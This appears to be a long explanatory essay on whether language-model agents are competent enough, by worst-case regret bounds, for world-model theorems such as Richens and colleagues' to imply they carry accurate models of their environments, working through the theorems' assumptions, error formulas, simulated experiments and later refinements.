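# Do the measured success rates of language-model agents meet the assumptions of world-model theorems?

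## What the theorems assume and why it matters for language models

World-model theorems are mathematical results about agents, which are systems that choose actions to achieve goals. They prove that if an agent does well enough on a wide enough range of goals, its behaviour must contain an accurate model of its environment. Anyone who can see what the agent chooses for each goal can work out how the environment responds to actions. The best-known result is in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind. Other writers have since cited it in arguments about language-model agents, which are language models that use tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out tasks with many steps. Whether the theorem covers those agents depends on how well they perform by a stricter measure than most benchmarks report.

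The theorem bears on an old dispute over whether intelligent behaviour requires an internal model of the world. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can arise from a loop of sensing and acting without any inner representation of the surroundings. Conant and Ashby's good-regulator theorem of 1970 seemed to support the opposite view, with its slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues give it little weight, because a regulator that takes the same action in every situation can satisfy it. Newer theorems start from an agent's performance, and *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) describes two branches: agents that do well across altered versions of an environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it, and agents that do well on many goals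 in one fixed environment must have learned how that environment moves from state to state.

### A robot, a door and a lift

Suppose a robot delivers parcels in an office building. At each moment the building is in some state (where the robot stands, which doors are open, where the parcel is), and the robot takes an action. One door sticks. When the robot pushes it, the door opens with probability 0.7 and otherwise stays shut. That 0.7 is a *transition probability* (P), the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The robot's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick its next action, given its goal and what has happened so far. A language-model agent has a policy in the same sense, with the user's instruction as the goal.

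In these theorems, a *world model* is an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities whose error stays under a stated limit for every action in every state. For example, an estimate of 0.65 for the sticking door has an error of 0.05. Even an exact floor plan is not a world model in this sense, because it leaves out what happens when the robot pushes.

A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals. "Collect the parcel, open the door, reach room 12, return to the dock" has four sub-goals in a fixed order, so its *goal depth*, n, is 4. A goal can also offer a choice, which makes it an *either-or goal*. Suppose the robot has time for one attempt and must either push the sticking door open or get the lift to come by calling it, which works with probability 0.4. The robot's first action shows which alternative it treats as more likely to succeed.

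The best possible agent pushes the door and succeeds with probability 0.7. *Regret* (δ) is the share of this best achievable probability that an agent loses. A robot that pushes the door has a regret of 0, although it fails three times in ten. A robot that calls the lift succeeds with probability 0.4, so its regret is 1 − 0.4/0.7, or about 0.43. A regret of 1 means that the agent never succeeds, although success is possible.

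A *regret bound* is a guarantee that regret is at most δ on every goal in a stated set. If the robot has a regret bound of 0.2, it cannot choose to call the lift. An observer who knows neither probability but sees the robot push the door can then infer that the door's chance of opening is at least 0.8 times the lift's chance of coming. Enough well-chosen either-or goals narrow the door's probability to a small range around 0.7, and the guaranteed range shrinks as regret falls or goal depth grows.

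Besides competence, the 2025 theorem requires a finite environment in which every state is reachable from every other and probabilities stay fixed over time, which rules out, for example, a door that wears out. The agent must also see the whole state and choose deterministically. Language-model agents commonly fail both requirements, because they see one screen or one file at a time and usually pick their words partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to partly hidden environments and to agents that randomise. For agents that randomise, the proof requires a regret below one half, and the recovered model is less accurate. Partial observation and random choice therefore no longer exclude language-model agents by themselves, which leaves competence as the condition to check.

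### The inference and its weak premise

The argument that people draw from the theorems takes three lines:

1. An agent that is competent enough across enough goals must carry a world model.
2. Language-model agents are that competent.
3. So language-model agents carry a world model.

The conclusion follows if both premises hold. The first premise is a theorem, given its conditions. The second is a claim about language-model agents, which has to be tested by measuring what the agents do because it can't be established by proof.

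Agents now score highly on many benchmarks, but a high success rate does not by itself establish a regret bound. A *success rate* is the share of attempts that a benchmark scores as successful, typically averaged over many tasks, whereas a regret bound concerns the worst goal in the set. Suppose there are a hundred deliveries, and a perfect robot could complete each one every time. Robot A always completes 95 of them and never completes the other five, because they lie behind a type of handle that it cannot work. Robot B completes each of the hundred with probability 0.6. Robot A has a success rate of 95% and an *average regret* of 0.05, compared with 60% and 0.4 for Robot B.

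Robot A would rank far above Robot B on a leaderboard, but the only regret bound that holds for it is δ = 1, which every agent satisfies, so nothing follows from it. Robot B satisfies a bound of 0.4 on all hundred deliveries. If these were the goals that the theorem requires, it would apply to Robot B, despite its lower score. The bound matters because the inference is made from the agent's choices. An observer who sees Robot A choose the lift over a door cannot tell whether the door seldom opens or has the wrong kind of handle. Robot B's bound limits how bad any single choice can be.

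A success rate also doesn't measure regret unless the best achievable rate is known. A 70% success rate is optimal for the sticking door, but on a task that a careful expert always completes, it means a regret of at least 0.3. When tasks have known, repeatable solutions, we can reasonably assume that the best achievable rate is close to 1 and treat an agent's failure rate on a task as its regret on that task. Estimating that failure rate requires many runs of each task, though. Running many tasks once each gives only the average, which doesn't show whether failures are spread across all the tasks or concentrated in some of them.

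Cifuentes notes that the number of goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially with n, so nobody could test all of them even for modest depths. The proof by Richens and colleagues uses far fewer, n either-or goals for each probability it recovers, but nobody designed the usual agent benchmarks around those goals. A high score on other tasks is at best indirect evidence about how an agent would do on them. The inference is uncertain because language models sometimes pass a benchmark and then fail trivial variations of it, as Millière and Buckner (2026) note in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. This can happen because the test items, or something close to them, were in the training data, or because the model exploited a superficial pattern.

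### What people have built on the theorems

Richens and colleagues use some of the boldest wording themselves. Their lay summary of *General agents need world models*, which accompanied the paper at ICML 2025 (a leading machine-learning conference), concludes that there is "no capability without understanding". It compares an agent to a person who must learn a mental model of the board, the moves and the opponent to play chess. Their poster of the same title announces "No model-free path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

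Richens and colleagues connect the theorem to foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models, through a possible mechanism. A system under pressure to keep its regret low across varied training tasks would have to learn an implicit world model, which could then support abilities that nobody trained the system to have. They offer this as support for an existing hypothesis about where such abilities come from, but they tested no language model.

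Suwandi (2025) goes further in a blog post, *No World Model, No General AI*. The post starts from a March 2023 remark by Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, that large neural networks learn world models when they learn to predict the next word. According to Suwandi, the theorem shows this to be "not just a hypothesis, but a fundamental law governing all general agents". The post reproduces the full definition of the regret bound but offers no evidence that any language model satisfies it. Without that evidence, the theorem cannot confirm Sutskever's remark about networks that predict text, because it applies to agents with a guaranteed level of success at reaching goals.

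*Qwen-AgentWorld*, published by the Qwen Team in June 2026, introduces language models that predict what a terminal, web page or phone screen will show after an agent acts. Its introduction cites Richens and colleagues as establishing world models "not merely as useful but as necessary for general-purpose agents". This is roughly right if "general-purpose" means "satisfying the regret bound", but the introduction does not address whether any existing agent satisfies it. The team uses the result to argue for building world models, because in its view research on language-model agents has focused almost entirely on the policy. The introduction later cites the same paper for the claim that an agent able to predict the outcome of its actions can in principle do no worse than one that cannot. That claim is plausible, but the theorem proves that an agent satisfying the regret bound must have a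 world model, not that having a world model helps an agent perform well.

The word "understanding" in the lay summary also deserves some suspicion. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) borrow a thought experiment from Douglas Hofstadter, in which falling dominoes form a computer that tests whether a number is prime. A perfect model of which domino knocks over which would predict everything that happens when the input is 641, but it would not explain that one particular domino never falls because 641 is prime. Gupta and Pruthi argue that a world model is not enough for understanding, though they do not deny that AI systems can understand things. The 2025 theorem paper makes no claim about understanding, and its limitations section explicitly leaves out deeper conclusions about what an agent knows.

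### Doubts about the premise, and what failure would mean

Richens and colleagues, who proved the theorem, also express the clearest published doubt that real agents satisfy its bound. They write that a realistic agent could be highly competent at some goals of a given depth and fail others completely, which is Robot A's situation, and that such an agent violates every bound that would let the theorem imply anything. The small agent they trained for their experiments violated these bounds too, although its choices still revealed a fairly accurate model.

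*World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, a position paper for ICML 2026, accepts that language-model agents perform at superhuman levels in games, mathematics and coding, where a failed attempt costs little, but argues that this success has not carried over to areas where every action is expensive, such as running robots. Such uneven competence matters more to a worst-case guarantee than to an average. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) discuss related results that recover an agent's goals from its behaviour. Like the world-model theorems, these results assume full observation, but they also assume optimal choice and perfect generalisation to new environments. Arghal, Chen and colleagues judge these assumptions unlikely to hold for language-model agents. Their judgement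 does not address the regret bound, which is a weaker requirement than optimality, but it reflects a similar gap between idealised and real agents.

Even if the doubters are right that no current system satisfies a useful bound, language-model agents might still have world models. The theorem proves that an agent satisfying a bound has a world model, but it doesn't cover agents without a bound. An agent might know exactly how a building works and still fail because it plans badly, a possibility Richens and colleagues raise themselves. Millière and Buckner make the general point that a system can fail a task for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

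Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model that OpenAI released in 2025, steer through fully visible mazes. In one maze with two equally short routes, it reached the goal in 75.5% of attempts, and in 71.4% when a useless key lay on one of the routes. Moves in these mazes always have the same effect, so a perfect agent would succeed every time, and the two figures correspond to average regrets of about 0.25 and 0.29. The model also chose worse moves as the mazes grew larger and more cluttered. Yet the researchers could train small classifiers, known as probes, to read from the model's internal activity a coarse map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, as well as some of the moves it was about to make. This map is closer to a floor plan than to a table of transition probabilities, so it falls short of a world model in the theorems' sense, but it shows that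 an agent with a mediocre success rate can carry usable information about its surroundings.

*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) describes the world models of current language-model agents as implicit and fragmented, spread over the model's weights, its prompts, its stored notes and the software around it, where they are hard to inspect or update. This fragmentation doesn't settle the question either, because the theorems treat all these parts together as one policy and concern only how it behaves, not where it stores information.

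## The theorem on goals with many steps

These theorems consider only behaviour, so their conclusions depend heavily on which behaviour they define as competent. *General agents need world models*, the conference version of the paper by Richens, Abel, Bellot and Everitt, describes a simple kind of environment and a language for writing goals, and sets a minimum success rate for every goal up to a given depth. Theorem 1 uses that minimum to derive a limit on the error of a world model. Theorem 2 shows that no such limit exists for agents whose goals end after a single step.

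### The environment

The environment is a *controlled Markov process*: a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition probability for every combination of state, action and next state. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains agents by rewarding them, use the same model with a reward attached. Here the goal takes the place of the reward. The theorem assumes that:

- the environment has finitely many states and actions, with at least two actions;
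- the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on anything earlier;
- the transition probabilities stay fixed over time;
- some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other;
- the agent sees the whole state;
- the agent chooses deterministically, so the same history and goal always produce the same action.

Cifuentes showed how to do without the last two conditions, but the other four remain. These four matter because the proof relies on counting the results when the agent repeats one action in one state many times. The agent must always be able to return to that state, and each repetition must be independent of the earlier ones, with the same outcome probabilities.

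Software often breaks the condition that an agent can return to an earlier state. After an agent sends an email or deletes the only copy of a file, no sequence of actions restores the earlier state, so the agent can't try the same thing fifty times from that state. A tester could solve this by adding a reset to the available actions, which is easy in a simulated web shop but impossible in a real one.

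### The goals

Richens and his co-authors write goals in a fragment of linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. A basic goal consists of a set of acceptable states or actions and one of three times: *Now* (the current step), *Next* (the step after it) or *Eventually* (any later step, with no deadline).

Basic goals combine into sequences, whose length is the goal depth n. For example, a cleaning robot might have to reach the kitchen eventually and turn on the dishwasher in the next step. If it reaches the kitchen and does something else first, it fails the whole goal and gets no second attempt. A goal can also consist of alternative sequences, and its depth is then the length of the longest one.

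Linear temporal logic also has an *Always* operator, but these goals do not use it. They therefore cannot include standing conditions such as "never change the customer's address", which people often give language-model agents. The theorem covers only completing steps in order, so an agent could meet its assumptions while being careless about everything else.

### The bounded agent and the error formula

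Definition 5 of the paper states the competence condition. An agent is a *bounded goal-conditioned agent* if, for every goal of depth at most n,

probability that the agent achieves the goal ≥ (1 − δ) × highest probability that any policy could reach.

The δ that the paper calls a failure rate is the regret bound from the previous section. The definition requires only that the agent meet this bound. Older results, such as Leonard Savage's, start from axioms about rational preferences, which Richens and colleagues say current agents do not satisfy.

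Theorem 1 states that the policy of such an agent fixes an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, and that each estimate satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The paper proves the theorem with a procedure that returns the estimates, using the policy as its only information about the environment. The procedure works for every agent that meets the definition, however it was built or trained, and for every environment that meets the assumptions.

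### How a choice reveals a probability

In the sticking-door example, the door opens with probability 0.7. A tester gives the robot an either-or goal: press the green button first and then see the door open *at most* k times in ten pushes, or press the red button first and then see it open *more than* k times in ten pushes. The buttons only record which alternative the robot has picked. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, calls them markers and the whole arrangement a bet. Whichever button it presses, the robot must then push the door ten times, and it can't influence how often the door opens.

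The tester repeats the question with larger and larger k. The chance of at most five openings is 15%, of at most six 35%, of at most seven 62%, and of at most eight 85%. A perfect agent therefore bets on "more than k" up to k = 6 and on "at most k" from k = 7 onwards. The switch at seven out of ten gives the tester an estimate of 0.7 without knowing anything about the door beforehand. In general, a perfect agent switches at the median number of successes. The median differs from the average by at most one, so with m tries the estimate is off by at most 1/m.

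An agent with a regret bound of δ may pick the worse alternative, but only if that alternative's chance of success is at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). This minimum is 0.44 for δ = 0.2, 0.33 for δ = 0.5 and about 0.01 for δ = 0.99. For ten pushes of the sticking door, an agent with δ = 0.2 must still switch at exactly seven. With δ = 0.5 it can switch at six, seven or eight. With δ = 0.99 it can switch anywhere from three to ten, so the tester learns very little from where it switches.

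More tries narrow the range again, because over hundreds of pushes the share of openings rarely strays far from 0.7. Even an agent with a high δ then has few values of k at which it can choose wrongly. The proof makes this precise with Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can fall far from its average. A goal with m tries has a depth of 2m + 1, because the button takes one sub-goal and each try takes two. The first of these two is to reach the door and push it, and the second is to get the required result. Replacing m with (n − 1)/2 gives the formula in Theorem 1.

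The robot has to press the button as its very first action, because pressing it is a *Now* sub-goal, so it cannot test the door a few times before deciding. A coding agent usually starts by reading files and running tests, but these can't inform a bet that it must place beforehand. It would have to know the probability already, from its training or its instructions.

The other feature is that the goal consists almost entirely of the bet. As Cifuentes points out, an agent that moves at random after the first step does as well as any other, because *Eventually* has no deadline and random movement always gets back to the door in the end. The agent needs only the probability and some arithmetic. But a real agent must also complete fifty return trips with limited time and memory, and giving up halfway counts as failure.

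### The depth and regret that the formula requires

The formula gives the largest error at P = 0.5, where P(1 − P) is largest. To keep the error there to at most 0.1, (n − 1)(1 − δ) must be at least 50. Halving the error takes about four times the depth.

| Regret bound δ | Depth for an error of at most 0.1 | Depth for an error of at most 0.05 | Depth for an error of at most 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
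| 0.01 | 52 | 204 | 5,052 |
| 0.2 | 64 | 251 | 6,251 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 401 | 10,001 |
| 0.99 | 5,001 | 20,001 | 500,001 |

(The test goals always have an odd depth, so in practice the even numbers go up by one.)

The formula allows for a lot of failure. For the same guaranteed accuracy, an agent that loses half of the achievable success on its worst goal needs only about twice the depth of one that loses a hundredth. Even an agent with δ = 0.99 must have an accurate model if its bound holds to a depth of 5,001, which means 2,500 tries. Richens and colleagues conclude that for any δ below 1, the recovered model can be as accurate as one likes if the depth n is large enough.

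At shallow depths the formula can be true but uninformative, because someone who ignores the agent and always guesses 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5. At P = 0.5 the bound is below 0.5 only when (n − 1)(1 − δ) exceeds 2, which requires more than 3 sub-goals for a perfect agent, more than 5 at δ = 0.5 and more than 201 at δ = 0.99.

The depths in the table are also sufficient but higher than necessary. They come from Chebyshev's inequality, which gives a loose bound because it has to hold for any distribution, while the number of openings follows a binomial distribution. Calculating directly from the binomial distribution at P = 0.5, ten tries (a depth of 21) keep the error within 0.1 for an agent with δ = 0.5, where the formula gives a depth of 101. For δ = 0.99, about 150 tries are enough, which is a depth of roughly 300 instead of 5,001. An agent that falls short of the depths in the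 table may therefore still have revealed a good model. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has since proved a tighter bound for individual transitions.

### One goal that always fails

When δ = 1, the theorem gives no guarantee at any depth, because the denominator of the formula is zero. Robot A in the previous section, whose five deliveries always fail, is an example. The theorem can give a guarantee for an agent that succeeds 1% as often as the best possible agent on every goal, but not for one that is perfect on all goals except one, on which it always fails.

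Lu and colleagues consider this a poor fit for real agents because one weak transition can dominate a worst-case guarantee even if it is irrelevant to most of what the agent does. Their examples of transitions that do matter come from web tasks, where success often depends on one step, such as logging in, choosing the right version of a product or submitting the checkout form. The regret bound does not distinguish between failing to log in and failing to operate an unused menu.

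They also prove that the problem gets worse with depth. For any suboptimal deterministic agent that uses only the current state and the goal, and for any δ below 1, there is a goal at some depth on which the agent breaks the bound. This is plausible because losses compound. An agent that loses 1% of the achievable success at each sub-goal keeps 37% of it after a hundred sub-goals and less than 1% after five hundred.

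This somewhat weakens the claim that any δ below 1 is good enough if n is large. The claim keeps δ fixed as n grows, but an imperfect agent's δ usually grows too. Language-model agents remember earlier steps, so the result of Lu and colleagues does not strictly cover them, but small losses compound for them as well. Suppose an agent always places the right bet, and its only weakness is a small chance of breaking off on each return trip to the door. To keep δ at 0.5 over the fifty tries that the formula requires, it must complete each trip with a probability of at least 98.6%. Over the ten tries that the direct calculation requires, 93.3% is enough. The agent must therefore be much more reliable than "δ = 0.5" suggests, though not superhumanly so.

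### How many goals the proof needs

The proof needs the regret bound to hold for only n either-or goals per transition, one for each value of k. In the appendix by Richens and colleagues, n is the number of tries, so the number of goals is about half the goal depth. A complete failure on an unrelated goal does not affect the proof. A complete failure on one of the test goals for the sticking door can spoil the estimate for that door, but not the estimates for other transitions.

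The total number of test goals still grows quickly. The paper's experiment used a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, which has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With fifty tries for each, a full set comes to 100,000 test goals. According to Nayebi, the number generally grows in proportion to the number of tries, the number of actions and the square of the number of states. Even a program of modest size, with 1,000 distinct screens and 50 actions, has 50 million combinations, which must then be multiplied by the number of tries.

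A tester can save a lot of this work. In the experimental world, each action in each state had at most 5 possible results, so a tester who knew which ones were possible could cut 2,000 combinations to 500. The tester also doesn't need to ask about every k, because starting in the middle and halving the remaining range each time finds the switch in about 6 questions instead of 50. That brings the total down to 3,000 questions. The full set of goals in the theorem is far larger. Cifuentes's formula puts it on the order of 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰ for a world of this size, even at a depth of one.

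The goals are also very long when written in the formal language, which has no way to express a count. "At most 25 openings in fifty pushes" must be written as a list of every order in which those openings could occur, and the two alternatives together list 2⁵⁰ sequences, about a thousand trillion. This is mainly a problem for formal agents, since a language model can read the same goal as one English sentence.

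Cifuentes avoids it with simpler bets that compare an unbroken run of successes with an unbroken run of failures. If a perfect agent facing the sticking door can bet on either three openings in a row or one failure to open, it picks the three openings, because their probability is 0.34 and the probability of a failure is 0.30. If the choice is between four openings in a row and one failure, it picks the failure, because four openings have a probability of only 0.24. These two choices place P between 0.68 and 0.72. The deeper of the two goals has a depth of 9, and Theorem 1 guarantees an error of no more than 0.23 at that depth. For agents with a δ below one half, the error with these bets shrinks roughly in proportion to log n/n, faster than the 1/√n of Theorem 1.

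All of these totals count questions that the agent answers with only its first action. Checking that the agent satisfies the regret bound takes much more work, because the tester has to let the agent pursue each goal to the end many times and compare its success rate with the best achievable rate. For these goals, the best achievable rate depends on P, so a tester who can calculate the regret already knows the probability that the procedure is supposed to recover. This isn't a problem in a simulator, where the designers set the probabilities. Elsewhere, the belief that an agent meets the bound has to be based on its performance on other tasks.

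### Outcomes that are nearly certain

Language-model agents do much of their work in software, where a command usually does the same thing every time and P is close to 0 or 1. The formula requires much less depth there, because P(1 − P) is small. At P = 0.99 and δ = 0.5, a depth of 5, or two tries, keeps the error below 0.1, whereas the same accuracy at P = 0.5 took a depth of 101.

At exactly 0 or 1, the bound on the error is zero for any δ below 1. The appendix explains why. If the door never opens, a bet on "more than k" openings cannot succeed for any k, and an agent that takes it has a regret of 1. An agent with a smaller regret bound must therefore bet on "at most k" from k = 0 onwards, and the estimate comes out as 0. If the door always opens, the same reasoning gives an estimate of 1. (The appendix names the wrong alternative at this point, a slip that doesn't affect the result. The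 printed algorithm also differs slightly from the proof: it starts at k = 1 and subtracts half a step, so with fifty tries it would return 0.01 and not 0.)

This exactness is of limited use to an observer, who doesn't know in advance that the door always opens. If an agent with δ = 0.5 bets on fifty openings out of fifty, the observer can conclude only that P is at least 0.978. The test can also miss rare events. Suppose that a command fails once in a thousand uses. A perfect agent will bet on "no failures" in any run of up to 692 tries, just as it would for a command that never fails. Its choices first differ at 693 tries, which is a depth of 1,387.

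Richens and colleagues acknowledge this and note that an agent that is imperfect, or competent only to a limited depth, may not need to learn the least likely transitions. They find this intuitive, because such an agent can make do with a sparse model of what commonly happens. In software, however, the unlikely transition may be the one that matters most. For example, a script might work 999 times and wipe the database on the thousandth. A model that gives this failure a probability of zero is off by only 0.001, which is a tiny error in the theorem's terms.

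If the tester knows beforehand that every action has a fixed result, a single try at one either-or goal of depth 3 is enough to settle each transition, for any δ below 1. For deterministic software, then, breadth is a harder requirement than long chains of sub-goals, because the agent must not fail completely on the test goal for any transition that the model is supposed to include.

### Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes

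The formula in Theorem 1 divides by zero at n = 1, so it gives no bound for agents with one-step goals. Theorem 2 concerns a *myopic* agent, one that is optimal for every goal of the form "be in one of these states at the next step". It shows that the agent's choices place no limit on any transition probability, so no better proof could recover a world model from them.

The proof relies on cases where every action is equally good. To be optimal for next-step goals, an agent needs only a table listing an optimal action for each state and each set of target states. If all actions in an environment have the same effects, like buttons all wired to the same door, then any action is optimal, whether the door opens one time in ten or nine times in ten. Every possible table is therefore consistent with such an environment whatever the value of P, so an observer who sees the whole table cannot exclude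 any value from 0 to 1.

Nayebi connects this with the weakness of the good-regulator theorem, since a constant policy can be good enough for immediate control but fail once a task needs several coordinated steps. The agent in Theorem 1 has to reveal a probability because it must compare counts over repeated tries, and a one-step goal contains no count. For language models, a perfect score on tasks that end after one action would therefore not support the inference to a world model. Theorem 2 shows only that myopic agents do not need a world model to succeed, so they may still have one.

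### What the theorem leaves open

Besides the restriction to full observation, Richens and colleagues note in their limitations section that the theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses one, for instance to plan. The recovered model is also a model of the real environment, which may differ from what the agent believes. They describe a variant for beliefs, in which the same procedure recovers the agent's own world model, correct or not, if the agent acts almost optimally according to that model. This variant assumes that the agent has a world model, so it can't be evidence that one exists.

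If competence over long horizons implies an accurate model, an agent can't be competent over long horizons where an accurate model can't be learned. Richens and colleagues conclude in their discussion section that agents with a regret bound are effectively confined to "solvable" domains, where it is feasible to learn the underlying dynamics and use them to plan far ahead. In other domains, an agent has to keep learning as it acts, and the speed at which it can interact with the environment limits how fast it can learn. They expect the constraint to be even tighter in realistic environments, where some of the state is hidden or the past continues to matter.

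The theorem gives a reason to doubt that language-model agents satisfy the bound in open-ended work. An agent could learn all the rules of a file system or a board game, but open-ended work can also depend on a customer's patience, a colleague's reaction to an email or next month's prices. These may have no such rules, and nobody has learned to predict them well enough to plan fifty steps ahead. The theorem implies that no agent can meet a useful bound at large depths on a task that depends on such things until a person or system finds a way to predict them.

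## Simulated agents that fail some goals completely

Language-model agents, like most real agents, solve some tasks on every attempt and others on none, which breaks every useful regret bound. Two groups have built small agents that are uneven in this way in simulated worlds, where they could calculate each regret exactly. Richens and colleagues wanted to know whether their procedure still recovers a good model from such an agent, and Lu and colleagues which parts of the model a tester can trust.

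### Accurate models from agents that break the bound

Richens and colleagues used the randomly generated world of 20 states and 5 actions described in the previous section. Each agent learned from one record of 500 to 10,000 steps through this world, with every action chosen at random. They trained ten agents for each of eleven record lengths, and longer records produced more competent agents.

The tests used simple bets like those of Cifuentes, which set a run of successes against a run of failures. Once the agent has shown that it expects the sticking door to open more often than not, the tester offers it a run of, say, ten openings against one failure, then against two failures in a row, then three. Ten openings have a probability of 0.028, two failures 0.09 and three failures 0.027, so the perfect agent switches to the ten openings at three failures. The tester takes 2.5 failures as the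 break-even point and solves P¹⁰ = (1 − P)^2.5, where P is the probability that the door opens, which gives an estimate of 0.72.

At every training length and every depth from 10 to 600, the agents had a regret of 1 on some goals, so Theorem 1 guaranteed nothing about these agents. The models recovered from agents with enough experience were still accurate on average. At a maximum depth of 100, the mean error was 0.156 for agents trained on 500 steps, 0.051 for 4,000 steps and 0.032 for 10,000. The possible outcomes of an action in this world have an average probability of at least 0.2, so an error of 0.156 is large and 0.032 is fairly small.

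Richens and colleagues found the greatest depth at which each agent kept its average regret to 0.04. Across agents with different amounts of experience, the mean error fell roughly as one over the square root of that depth, the same rate as in Theorem 1. Giving the same agent deeper goals reduced the error only at first. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.032 at depth 100, and then only to 0.031 at depth 600. Experience made more difference. Training on twenty times as many steps cut the error at depth 600 by a factor of five, close to the 4.5 (the square root of 20) we would expect from estimating a probability by counting outcomes.

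In these tests, a small misjudgement can give an agent a regret of practically 1, so such a score doesn't show that the agent is helpless. Suppose an agent believes that a door opens with probability 0.75 when the true probability is 0.7, and it must choose between 100 openings in a row and 21 failures in a row. It estimates that the openings are slightly more likely, so it picks them. But 21 failures in a row happen about once in a hundred billion attempts, and 100 openings about once in three quadrillion, so its regret is 0.99997. The tester has already asked about runs of one to twenty failures, and the agent answered correctly each time. Its average regret is therefore about 0.05, although its worst is practically 1. The procedure returns 0.75, which is wrong by only 0.05.

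Mistakes like this do little harm to the recovered model because they happen near the switching point. Robot A, the delivery robot, fails for a different reason. It could never work one type of handle, so its choices at doors with that handle would not depend on how often those doors open, and the estimate could take any value.

### The agents planned on a learned model

According to Appendix D of the paper, the agents are model based. Each learned a table of transition probabilities from its record and used the table to plan. Given a bet, the agent calculated the probability of each run from these estimates, picked the likelier one and worked out a route back to the state in question. The recovery procedure had access only to the agent's choices, not to the table.

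The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model from an agent that has one, even when the agent's worst regret is 1. It does not test whether a competent agent must have a model even if nobody built it around one, which is what people who cite the theorem care about. The evidence would have been much stronger if the agents had learned their reactions directly, without a table.

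The result from these simulated agents is weak evidence about language models. Each simulated agent based all its answers about a transition on a single number, so the answers were consistent and switched only once. A language model might bet on "at most six", then on "more than seven", then on "at most eight", depending on how the tester phrased the question, and the estimate would then not reflect anything stable. The simulated agents also followed their plans without mistakes, so their regret came from errors in their tables, whereas a language-model agent can lose track of a task or misuse a tool. For language models too, a regret of 1 on some goals does not by itself prevent an accurate reading. Richens and colleagues suggest trying the procedure on existing agents that follow arbitrary goals in temporal logic. That would be a better test if the agents had been trained without an explicit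 model.

### A theorem for average regret

Nayebi has since proved a version of the experimental result that applies to any agent, however it was built, including agents that randomise. It goes back to the bets in Theorem 1 ("at most k" or "more than k" successes in n tries) and takes the average regret, δ̄, over all of these bets for all transitions. The average error of the recovered model is then at most

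t/√n + δ̄/c, plus a remainder that shrinks as 1/n,

where t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)) and c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ). The tester can choose any γ between 0 and ½, and would choose the one that makes the total smallest.

The number γ separates lopsided bets from those close to a coin flip. A wrong choice on a lopsided bet adds a lot of regret, so an agent with low average regret can't make many such mistakes. Mistakes on the near coin flips add little regret, but these bets lie close to the switching point, so getting them wrong barely changes the estimate.

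With an average regret of 0.04 and 100 tries, the best choice of γ gives a bound of about 0.22, excluding the remainder. This is several times the error that Richens and colleagues measured in their better-trained agents. Since c is always less than 1, the bound never falls below the average regret, however many tries the goals contain.

That floor makes the theorem much less useful in large environments. The theorem averages over every combination of state, action and next state, and most of these combinations are usually impossible. In a world of 20 states, the probabilities of the 20 possible next states add up to 1, so they average 0.05. A model that gives every transition a probability of zero therefore has an average error of 0.05. An agent that always bets on "at most k" has an average regret of about 0.05 or less, although it has no information about the world. In a program with 1,000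 screens the figure is 0.001, so a tester would need to show an average regret below 0.001 for the theorem to be informative.

In the theorems on partly hidden environments, Nayebi deals with one-sided tests by requiring each of the two answers to be clearly right in some minimum share of cases. In a fully visible environment, a tester could get a similar effect by testing only transitions known to be possible. Either way, the theorem averages over a specific family of bets, so a benchmark's average success rate cannot replace that average.

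### Why imperfect agents break every bound eventually

Lu and colleagues treat uneven competence as normal for a general agent, and support this with the impossibility result from the previous section (Proposition 3.1). The proof starts with a goal on which the agent loses a share γ of the achievable success. It then builds a longer goal that requires the agent to achieve the first one and return to the starting state N times. The agent keeps at most (1 − γ)^N of the achievable success on the longer goal. If it loses 5% each time, its total loss exceeds a bound of 0.5 after 14 repetitions and a bound of 0.99 after 90.

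The proposition is narrower than the paper's phrase "general agents are not universal" suggests. It lets depth grow without limit, whereas Theorem 1 needs a bound on regret only up to one fixed depth. An agent that loses 0.5% of the achievable success at each sub-goal has a regret of 0.4 at depth 101, which is low enough for Theorem 1 to guarantee an error of at most 0.1. This guarantee holds even though the same agent's regret exceeds 0.5 at depth 139.

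The proposition also covers only deterministic agents without a memory, which are much weaker than language-model agents. For example, such an agent can never achieve the goal "push the door, and later ring the bell from the same spot", because it does the same thing every time it stands on that spot. Its regret is already 1 at a depth of 2, without any repetition. A language-model agent can check its transcript to see what it has already done.

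Memory can also stop losses from compounding. Suppose a coding agent has a 5% chance of settling on the wrong command for building a program. Once the right command has worked, the agent can find it in the transcript and reuse it 99 times, so its loss over all 100 repetitions stays at 5%. The proof excludes this because it assumes that the agent approaches each repetition as if it were the first. Random slips still compound, but the proposition doesn't rule out language-model agents satisfying a bound at the depths Theorem 1 needs.

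### Certifying one transition at a time

Since they do not expect a bound to hold everywhere, Lu and colleagues test each transition separately. The procedure works as follows:

1. The tester picks a transition, a number of tries n, a tolerated regret δ below 0.5 and a reference value for P.
2. For each r from 0 to n − 1, the tester offers an either-or goal: press one button and then get *exactly* r successes in n tries, or press the other button and then get exactly r + 1.
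3. The tester converts each choice into a limit on P, assuming that the agent's regret on that goal is at most δ. If the agent picks r, then P is at most (r + 1)/(n + 1 − δ(n − r)). If it picks r + 1, then P is at least (r + 1)(1 − δ)/(n + 1 − (r + 1)δ).
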